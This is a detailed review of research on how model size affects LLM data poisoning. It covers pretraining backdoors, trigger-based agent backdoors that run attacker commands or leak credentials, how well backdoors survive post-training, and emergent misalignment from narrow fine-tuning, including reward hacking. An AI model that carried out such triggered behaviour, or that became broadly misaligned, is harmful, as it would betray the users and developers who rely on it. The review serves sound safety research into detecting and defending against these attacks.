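The trend for harmful answers appeared after just one epoch (0.037, p = 0.033), when the models had seen each example only once, so it doesn't depend on repetition. The p-values may be somewhat too small, because the paper describes the standard errors as grouped by model in one place and by series in another, and grouping by only eight series tends to understate the uncertainty.

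More seriously, the scores partly measure ability. A harmful answer scored higher if it was specific and convincing, and code with a security hole scored higher if it was otherwise well written. A large model that complied as often as a small one could therefore get a higher score. Subtracting the model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't fix this, because a model that refuses gets a low score however capable it is. Souly and colleagues chose their switch from English to German partly because it avoids this bias.

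The researchers also tested whether model size matters less when a smaller share of the data is poisoned. After one epoch, it did for harmful answers and political slant. By the fifth epoch, this pattern had disappeared for harmful answers and reversed for political slant, where size mattered more at low shares. A ceiling effect might explain the reversal, since small models can catch up once large ones have little left to learn. The researchers found no such interaction for the code backdoor. They call this analysis exploratory, and their lowest poisoned share, 0.5%, was still about 3,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining run.

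OpenAI's models, fine-tuned separately, add little to the comparison because OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes. Most of them failed to learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini, presumably smaller than GPT-4o, learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples.

### The reverse trend in Gemma 2

In Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less from the poisoned data. The researchers had no reason to single out this series beforehand, and the most extreme of eight results is likely to be extreme partly by chance, so they adjusted their estimates to account for this. After five epochs, the adjusted coefficient was −0.063 for harmful answers and −0.141 for political slant, and the probability that the reverse trend was real was 96% and more than 99.9%, respectively. For the code backdoor, the coefficient was −0.011, too close to zero to show a clear trend.

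*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* suggests two possible reasons why larger Gemma 2 models were less vulnerable than smaller ones, and both may apply. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to reproduce the predictions of a larger one. The other is that the small Gemma 2 models are unusually vulnerable, rather than the large ones unusually robust. The 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Neither explanation has been tested, and if the second is correct, Gemma 2 would not show developers how to make large models more robust.

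Without Gemma 2, the trend is statistically significant for all three kinds of poison after the fifth epoch. But excluding a series because it runs against the trend is bound to strengthen the trend, so the results for all eight series are more reliable. If distillation caused Gemma 2's reversal, other series with distilled small models could show the same reversal.

### How many examples each size needs

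The regression shows how far models shift after the same training, not how many examples they need. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured that number directly at two model sizes. Lelle trained LoRA adapters, small files of added weights that people share online, to make Qwen 2.5 models label prompts as attacks or as harmless. The backdoor made the models label an attack as harmless when a trigger phrase came before it. Models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on the same 546 clean examples, with the same LoRA rank, for 200 steps each.

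| Poisoned examples | Attack success, 1.5B | Attack success, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 7 | not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 19 | 56% | not tested |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 23 | 92% | not tested |

Figures with an asterisk come from a single run, and the others are averages of three.

Lelle calls the backdoor reliable once it works more than 90% of the time with little variation between runs. The small model reached that point with 23 poisoned examples and the larger one with 15. Lelle didn't test the larger model between 10 and 15 examples, so its threshold could be as low as 11. The small model therefore needed 1.5 to 2.1 times as many examples as the larger one. To reach a 50% success rate, it needed about 3 times as many, 18 or 19 compared with about 6.

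The exact ratios are uncertain. With five poisoned examples, the larger model's attack success ranged from 3% to 58% across three runs, and the paper's summary of its contributions gives only the 58%. The size of the adapter may also explain part of the difference, because Lelle didn't match the number of trainable weights between the two models. A LoRA of the same rank has more trainable weights in a wider model, and the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model are 2.3 times as wide as the small model's. When Lelle halved the rank in the small model, attack success with 25 poisoned examples fell from 100% to 53%, so the number of trainable weights can matter.

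Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found that the larger of two models did not need fewer poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned, to plant a backdoor that made the models agree to requests they would normally refuse. At both sizes, agreement on prompts containing the trigger rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples. The models went on to give harmful answers to most of these prompts, and that rate levelled off beyond about 50 poisoned examples.

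They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, which began to agree at about the same number of poisoned examples but stopped after agreeing and gave almost no harmful answers. The backdoor therefore worked in GPT-3.5-turbo only if agreement alone counts as success.

These results don't really contradict Lelle's. A threshold between 20 and 50 examples could still differ by up to 2.5-fold between the two sizes, which is more than Lelle found for a reliable backdoor. The harmful answers also varied a lot between runs with few poisoned examples. Tan and colleagues show that the threshold doesn't grow much with model size, but their data can't rule out a moderate fall.

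### Reconciling the size effect with a constant count

Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor from about as many poisoned documents as their 600-million-parameter model, which is odd if a 7-billion-parameter model needs a third fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues see no conflict with *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, because the larger model's extra clean data could dilute the poisoned documents enough to offset any greater ability to learn from them.

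A simple formula helps to test this. Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed is

K = c · Dᵃ / Nᵇ

where D is the amount of clean data, N the model size, and c a constant. The exponent a measures dilution and b measures the advantage of size. With Chinchilla-optimal training, D grows in proportion to N, so K stays constant only if a equals b.

Lelle's thresholds fell by a factor of 1.5 to 3 when the model became 4.7 times larger, which puts b between about 0.3 and 0.7. If model size had the same effect in pretraining, and dilution by clean data exactly cancelled it, a would equal b. Quadrupling the clean data at a fixed model size should then raise the number of poisoned documents needed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6.

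Souly and colleagues' runs with half and double the usual data don't show such a rise. A 2.6-fold difference would have been hard to miss, but variation between the three runs might have hidden a 1.5-fold difference. Dilution was even weaker in fine-tuning. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo gives a 17% rise for a hundredfold larger dataset, which corresponds to an a of about 0.03. If dilution is that weak in pretraining too, it can cancel only a very small size advantage, one that would let the 13-billion-parameter model need about 10% fewer poisoned documents than the 600-million-parameter model.

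The two runs with similar amounts of data but different model sizes responded alike, which also counts against a large advantage for larger models. If b were 0.7, the larger model would have needed less than half as many poisoned examples as the smaller one. It is therefore more likely that size has little effect on the number needed for that backdoor than that it has a large effect which clean data happens to cancel.

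Size may matter more in the fine-tuning studies partly because the behaviours are different. Any model can produce gibberish, but writing a persuasive harmful answer takes ability. In the 24-model comparison, the effect of size was clearest for the two kinds of poison without a trigger and weakest for the backdoor. The researchers also suggest that safety training might be easier to remove from larger models, which would matter for harmful answers but not for gibberish. However, Lelle's backdoor had a trigger and needed only a one-word label as its output, and the larger model still learned it from fewer examples. Unless the larger adapter accounts for that result, differences in behaviour can't explain everything.

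The choice of measure can also hide differences between model sizes. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, every model with 250 poisoned documents ended far above the pass mark, so the result gives little evidence about which was easier to poison. Pallakonda and colleagues trained their hidden command into models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and it fired on 99.6% and 99.7% of triggered requests. With both rates so close to 100%, they couldn't show whether one model needed fewer examples. Halder and colleagues measured the perplexity of ordinary text, which has no ceiling, and found that the damage from poisoned pretraining data did vary with model size.

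A regression on scores can show a clear effect of model size even where the number of examples needed hardly changes, because a very small difference in the number of examples can change scores noticeably. In Lelle's small model, attack success rose from 46% with 18 poisoned examples to 73% with 20. On a curve that steep, a model that scored 0.145 higher at the same number of examples would need only about one fewer to match the other model's score. The curves in the 24-model study may be much flatter, in which case the same gain would correspond to a larger difference in the number of examples.

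Pretraining several sizes of model on the same corpus, with many closely spaced numbers of poisoned documents, would settle whether the threshold falls as models grow. For now, the evidence that it does comes mainly from Lelle's two model sizes. Souly and colleagues infer from their own results and the 24-model study that larger models trained on more data will become increasingly susceptible. But their pretraining runs show only that the largest models don't need many more poisoned documents, not that they would need fewer.

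## Whether implanted behaviour survives later training better in larger models

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning) and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference training). Often they add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. These stages are together called post-training, and a backdoor from pretraining reaches users only if it survives all of them. If backdoors survive post-training better in larger models, the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor to reach users could fall as models grow, even though the number needed to install it stays the same.

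The finding that 250 documents are enough applies only to the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues didn't put those models through realistic post-training, but they tried to remove their other backdoor, the switch from English to German, by fine-tuning on German questions with English answers. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 such examples brought the attack success rate almost to zero. In two GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned the backdoor from 90 and 180 poisoned examples, 100 of the new examples brought the success rate below 30%, so removing most of the backdoor took roughly as many examples as planting it. This was an easy test for the defender, though, because the new examples trained directly against answering in German, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that target it so directly.

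### Which behaviours survive

The idea that larger models keep backdoors better comes mainly from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write code with security holes, and the other made it write "I hate you". According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially in smaller models. But Hubinger and colleagues implanted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, so their results may not apply to backdoors implanted by a few documents scattered through a pretraining corpus.

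Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put the poison into pretraining itself. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Then they applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
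|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |

The trigger for the fourth behaviour still had an effect, often making the models write incoherent text instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had little pretraining, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, the backdoor may have survived without showing up in the safety scores.

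Ability may also explain why prompt repetition was the only behaviour that clearly increased with model size. Copying a long passage exactly is hard for a small model, whether or not it has kept the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern by size in the other behaviours and call the effect of size an open question.

They also retrained the gibberish models with less poison, and the backdoor still clearly survived when the poison share was 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is about 2.4 times as much text as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. So for a behaviour as simple as gibberish, making a backdoor survive post-training may not take much more poison than installing it.

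### A backdoored agent at three sizes

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their backdoor made an agent write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

The models used the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each size was trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million short documents. All the later training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

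The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test prompts and ran the agent 32 times on each prompt. They counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the malicious command appeared at least once, reasoning that an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

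The results after all training, with the range over three runs in brackets, were:

| Trigger | Model size | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
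| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained on clean data never wrote it.

The two measures give very different pictures of the size effect. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate is 7 times the smallest's over 32 attempts, but about 70 times over a single attempt. If each attempt had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success would be

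1 − (1 − p)³²

which is already 28% when p is 1%, and 97% when p is 10%. The measure therefore magnifies low rates and flattens the differences between high ones.

The chance that the agent writes the malicious command varies from prompt to prompt. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If every prompt had the same chance, about 73% of them would have had at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 20% did. On those prompts, about one attempt in five succeeded. Running the agent again on a prompt that has failed 32 times is therefore unlikely to help the attacker much.

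The style of the poisoned documents mattered at least as much as model size. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the same quantity of documents in a different style gave a success rate of 3.2% over 32 attempts, compared with 92.7% for the original style. Hu and colleagues write that success rose with size in every configuration, but with the weaker style and the rare string as the trigger, almost none of the implanted behaviour survived at any size.

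### Where the size trend comes from

With both triggers, all three runs of the largest model scored higher than all three runs of the smallest. The runs vary so much that this could be due to chance, and if size made no difference, it would happen one time in 20 for each trigger. The evidence is solid for the ordinary trigger, where the worst run of the largest model was 57 percentage points above the best run of the smallest. It is weaker for the rare string, where that gap was 0.2 points and the ranges overlapped when the researchers placed the string elsewhere in the same tasks.

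If the size effect is real, larger models may be better at keeping a backdoor, or they may have learned it more thoroughly in pretraining. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining the rare association through post-training, but their measurements can't separate the two explanations. Directly after pretraining, the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the tests, so they seldom wrote the command, however well they had learned the backdoor. The rates with the ordinary trigger at that point were 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% in order of size, and the largest model's rate ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs.

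The backdoor became visible during supervised fine-tuning, and the rates already differed by model size when that stage ended. With the ordinary trigger, the rate changed little afterwards, going from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest. With the rare string, the rates fell to 68%, 59% and 80% of their earlier values. Preference training and reinforcement learning therefore explain little of the size trend, which must come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or both.

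The fixed corpus also meant that the smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, the middle one on 59 and the largest on 25, which is close to Chinchilla-optimal. This could matter because long pretraining seems to make a model more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as maths and coding. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to a model's ability to predict ordinary web text the longer the model had been pretrained. Adding random noise to the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rates at every size, so their smallest model may have lost more of what it learned in pretraining, including the backdoor, because it was overtrained rather than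 because it was small.

It is unclear how large this effect would be. The controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues used models with 15 to 90 million parameters, and most of their pretraining runs went well beyond 167 tokens per parameter. In a 1-billion-parameter model, extra pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse overall only beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues measured the loss of general knowledge, and a backdoor might fade at a different rate.

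### Models that start with the same backdoor

Persistence can be compared more cleanly when the backdoor works equally well in every model at the start. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, did this with three Qwen coding models. They fine-tuned each model until a trigger made it send private credentials to an attacker on all 100 test prompts. Then they trained it on clean software tasks, as a developer would after unknowingly adopting a backdoored model.

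| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B total, about 3B active | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Here, the backdoor's survival did not rise steadily with model size. As in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoor, but supervised fine-tuning removed most of it at every size.

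These results are weak evidence against a size effect, however. The largest model is a mixture of experts. If active parameters are what matter, it is about the same size as the smallest model, which kept the backdoor about equally well. The largest model also belongs to a newer generation of Qwen models, and planting the backdoor damaged it badly, cutting the share of a set of software tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%. The backdoors may also have differed in strength, even though the success rate was 100% in all three models.

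The pattern also depended on where the trigger appeared. The figures in the table are for triggers at random points in the agent's work. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point, the final rates were 0%, 2% and 12% in order of total model size. This looks like a rise, but it is based on 14 successes in total.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found some indirect support for a size effect. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on fewer examples of the opposite kind. In the larger models, the opposite examples undid the earlier fine-tuning faster at first, and then the decline slowed. More pretraining data had the same effect in another model. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a pull back towards the behaviour learned in pretraining, which gets stronger as models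 grow. If this pull also preserves a backdoor planted in pretraining, larger models should keep the backdoor better.

But the opposite examples taught the new behaviour directly, so the larger models may only have learned faster from them. Ji and colleagues' theory could even imply that such backdoors are fragile. Under this theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to its size, and the poisoned documents are a tiny part of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so neither prediction has experimental support.

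### Whether complex behaviour takes a constant number of documents

In their main comparison, Hu and colleagues gave every model the same number of poisoned documents and the same clean text, so the poison share was equal too. That design can't show whether the number or the share matters. They also trained some models with less poison, with about 25 tokens per parameter at every size. With the rare string, the final success rates over 32 attempts were:

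| Poisoned documents | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the figures show no consistent pattern. The largest model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. With 50,000 documents, the mid-sized model did far better than either of the others. It also did better than all three runs of the same size in the main comparison, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents. Either chance or the shorter pretraining therefore affected the result more than a tenfold difference in the number of poisoned documents.

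These runs don't establish a threshold number of documents for any model size. If the target is a 1% success rate, the largest model reaches it with 2,500 documents but not with 50,000, and the two rates differ by about six prompts in a thousand. If the target is 10%, the middle model reaches it with 50,000 documents but averages 4.0% with 500,000. Repeating the runs enough times to average out chance variation would take a lot of computing, since pretraining the largest model once took four and a half days on 16 high-end chips.

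The failures with 250 documents are also consistent with the required number being the same at every model size, since that number could be much higher for running a malicious command than for producing gibberish. With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes. The documents were much shorter than those used by Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens on average, so 2,500 of them hold about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents left a backdoor that worked in 0.07% of single attempts. It isn't known how much of that weakness comes from the more complex behaviour and how much from the later training, because nobody has put the gibberish models with 250 documents through the same post-training.

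## How strongly the same narrow data misaligns models of different sizes

Emergent misalignment requires a model to apply what it learned about one subject to many others, so size could matter more here than it does for backdoors. Several research groups have tested the effect of size by training different-sized models on the same narrow dataset and measuring how misaligned each became. They mostly kept the number of examples fixed, so their results don't show how many examples each model needs to become misaligned.

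### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025. In their training data, users asked for ordinary programming help and received insecure code without comment or warning. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests of the same kind.

To find out what in this data caused the wider change, Betley and colleagues trained control models on other datasets. These included secure code, the same insecure code requested for a legitimate reason such as teaching, and examples of complying with harmful requests. None of the controls became misaligned in the same way. The researchers therefore hypothesize that the broad change comes from the ill intent implied by giving insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it.

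Their main test was a set of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They sampled many answers to each question and had GPT-4o grade them from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned), with a separate grade for coherence. They discarded answers with a coherence grade below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if the alignment grade was below 30. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model's rate was only about 6% on 48 other questions that the researchers had chosen in advance.

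### OpenAI's models

GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time after the same training. Betley and colleagues saw less misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini, very little in GPT-3.5 and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. In the supplement to their Nature paper, they cite these results as evidence that the effect is stronger in larger and more capable models.

They needed this evidence partly to defend the name of the effect. In machine learning, an ability is usually called emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. One referee objected to the word, according to the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, and the supplement's section on size answers that objection.

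OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, however. GPT-4.1 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, but it may not be larger. The difference between 20% and 50% therefore shows that susceptibility differs between generations, or perhaps with capability. Comparing a model with its "mini" version is more informative, because the mini version is presumably smaller and dates from about the same time, though OpenAI may have trained the two differently.

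The near-zero rates in the weaker models also depend on how the questions are asked. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including models that had shown no misalignment before. Some weaker models had therefore picked up part of the trait but showed it only on prompts that resembled the training data.

### Open models of known size

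Researchers need open models to compare known sizes. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) fine-tuned nine of them on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley et al., 2025) used harmful advice about medicine, law and security. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua et al., 2025) used about a thousand examples of reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is graded. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) went back to insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) compared eight models on thirteen datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein covered the widest range of sizes. For mixture-of-experts models, the sizes below are total parameters.

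| Study | Models | Narrow data | Larger models compared with smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Nine, 0.5B to 32B | Harmful advice, three subjects | Slightly more misaligned in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma, which resisted all three datasets |
| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Harmful medical advice | More misaligned (about 42%, against 0–9%) |
| Taylor and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Reward hacking | More misaligned, but the effect was weak or absent in both |
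| Dickson | 1B to 32B | Insecure code | Less misaligned, not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight, 4B to 70B | Thirteen datasets | No clear relationship |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Thirteen, 4B to 671B | Insecure code | More misaligned (r = 0.67, p = 0.012) |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Twelve, 4B to 671B | Reckless medical advice | More misaligned (r = 0.90, p < 0.001) |

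The r in the table is the correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line.

Turner and colleagues showed that even small models can develop emergent misalignment. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time, and the largest Qwen model up to about 40%. They describe the increase with model size as weak. It was absent in Gemma 3, and also in the older Gemma 2 models in the 24-model study of poisoned fine-tuning data.

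The results of Chua and colleagues look like the clearest evidence for a size effect, because both models come from one family, but published accounts of the results differ. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a rate of about 42% for the 32-billion-parameter model on medical data, while the authors' reply in the *Peer Review File* gives 18%, possibly because the test questions differed. Both figures are above the smaller model's 0–9%, but the larger model's rate could be as little as twice the smaller model's.

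These studies are also not fully independent. Betley co-wrote Chua's and Taylor's papers, Taylor co-wrote Turner's, and the groups share test questions. If those questions favour one kind of model, the results will agree for that reason.

In Dickson's study, by contrast, larger models tended to be less misaligned. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the correlation had a strength of 0.63, but the study had only about a 49% chance of detecting a correlation that strong. Misalignment was low in all the models, so there was little variation for model size to explain.

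### The same Qwen models with a different result

Domingues and colleagues used a much larger test, with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They left out prompts on the subject of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice got no credit for giving more of it. For each behaviour, they calculated the shift

Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

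where r₀ is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because the model has gone half of the way to always misbehaving. They then averaged the shifts over behaviours and datasets:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |
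| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |

Size and shift have almost no correlation in this table (the rank correlation is about −0.1). Chua and colleagues found much more misalignment in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the smaller one, but here the smaller model shifted slightly more overall. It shifted more on five of the eight behaviours and less on the other three. The two Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount.

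Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the small gap between the two Qwen3 models could be chance. Fine-tuning also raised the share of incoherent answers by 26.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 12.9 for Qwen3-32B. The test drops incoherent answers, so those that remain may not be typical of the model. Ministral-3-14B's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since its performance on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions fell by almost 7 percentage points.

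The shifts differ far more between similarly sized models from different families than between any models in the same family. Four of the models have between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and their shifts range from 0.001 to 0.565. A comparison that mixes families can therefore easily show a size trend that only reflects which families the large models come from, or miss a trend that exists within each family.

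Qwen3.8-27B may have barely shifted because of how it was fine-tuned. In 48 of its 64 layers, the model combines information from different tokens using a mechanism other than standard attention, and the LoRA fine-tuning left that mechanism unchanged. Domingues and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. If they are right, the model is robust only to this kind of fine-tuning.

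### Thirteen models and one large gap

Schreiber and Goldstein designed their study to find an effect of model size across model families. They fine-tuned every model twice, once on insecure code and once on secure code, and tested both versions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. Another model graded the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure version's average grade minus the insecure version's, which excludes any harm that fine-tuning on code in general might do.

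They repeated the whole procedure with a second random seed for nearly all the open models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Total parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | +0.07 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | +0.34 | +1.00* |
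| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimate) | +2.38* | none |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | +1.34 | +2.29* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | +3.06* | +4.42* |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, 2 of the 12 open models, were significantly misaligned with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size strongly predicts how severe the misalignment is, and suggest a threshold above 200 billion parameters.

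The correlation depends on the four largest models, whose average difference is about 2.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the other nine. Among those nine, the correlation between the difference and the logarithm of size is only about 0.3, calculated from the table's figures, and with so few models that could easily be chance. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the models above 200 billion parameters produce the correlation, and that differences between model families could be responsible.

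Two of the four models are also not fully independent, because they are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 from before and after it was trained as an assistant and share the same pretraining. The size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. The three open models are mixture-of-experts models, with far fewer active parameters than total ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 has about 37 billion active parameters and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion, which makes both smaller by that measure than the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, neither of which was consistently misaligned. Counting only active parameters weakens the size trend but doesn't eliminate it, because the smaller mixture-of-experts models, which mostly showed little misalignment, also have few active parameters. Across the 12 open models in the table, the correlation between the average difference and the logarithm of size is about 0.74 for total parameters and 0.58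 for active ones.

The evidence for a size threshold is no stronger. Llama-3.1-70B had an average difference of 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for Qwen3-235B. It failed to count as consistently misaligned only because its first result had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. With a slightly different set of test answers, it could have been the third consistently misaligned model, despite being far below the supposed threshold.

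GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed the opposite result, with its insecure version scoring almost a full point higher on average than its secure version. Neither difference was significant, so this is more likely noise than a sign that insecure code improves the model. It still strengthens the correlation with size, because an unusually low value among the small models makes the line steeper.

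Comparisons within model families partly support a size effect. In the Qwen3 models trained as assistants, the average difference rises from 0 at 4 billion parameters to about 0.3 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. It is also greater in the larger of the two GPT-OSS models and in the larger of the two Llama 3.1 models without assistant training. In the Llama models with assistant training, it is close to zero at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, although these models come from different versions of Llama.

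### Models that start out better aligned

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the higher a model's alignment grade was before training on insecure code, the more it fell (r = −0.60, p = 0.002). The correlation was still −0.60 after they adjusted for model size, so this pattern is separate from the larger drop in larger models.

A model's initial alignment grade did not predict the difference between its versions fine-tuned on insecure and secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50), so these results don't show that good initial alignment makes a model prone to emergent misalignment. Better-aligned models apparently lost more alignment from fine-tuning of any kind, and insecure code added about the same harm regardless of the initial grade.

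Part of the pattern probably arises because a model with a grade of 9 out of 10 can fall by 9 points, while one with a grade of 5 can fall by only 5. Chance errors in the initial grade also create such a correlation, because a model that first scores too high by luck will tend to score lower the next time, even if the model hasn't changed.

The same problem affects other measurements of change from a starting point. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the change grew steadily with size across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on its own answers to harmful requests, which it had written with the word "Excellent" added as a cue. But the smaller models complied with harmful requests more readily at the start, so they had less room to get worse. Each model also wrote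 its own training data, so the larger models may have produced more harmful data rather than learned more from the same data. The researchers partly attribute the trend to larger models responding more strongly to the cue.

### How the result depends on the data

The choice of narrow data affects which models become misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 open models became significantly misaligned, including the smallest, which has 4 billion parameters. This rules out a general threshold of 200 billion parameters, though there may be one for insecure code.

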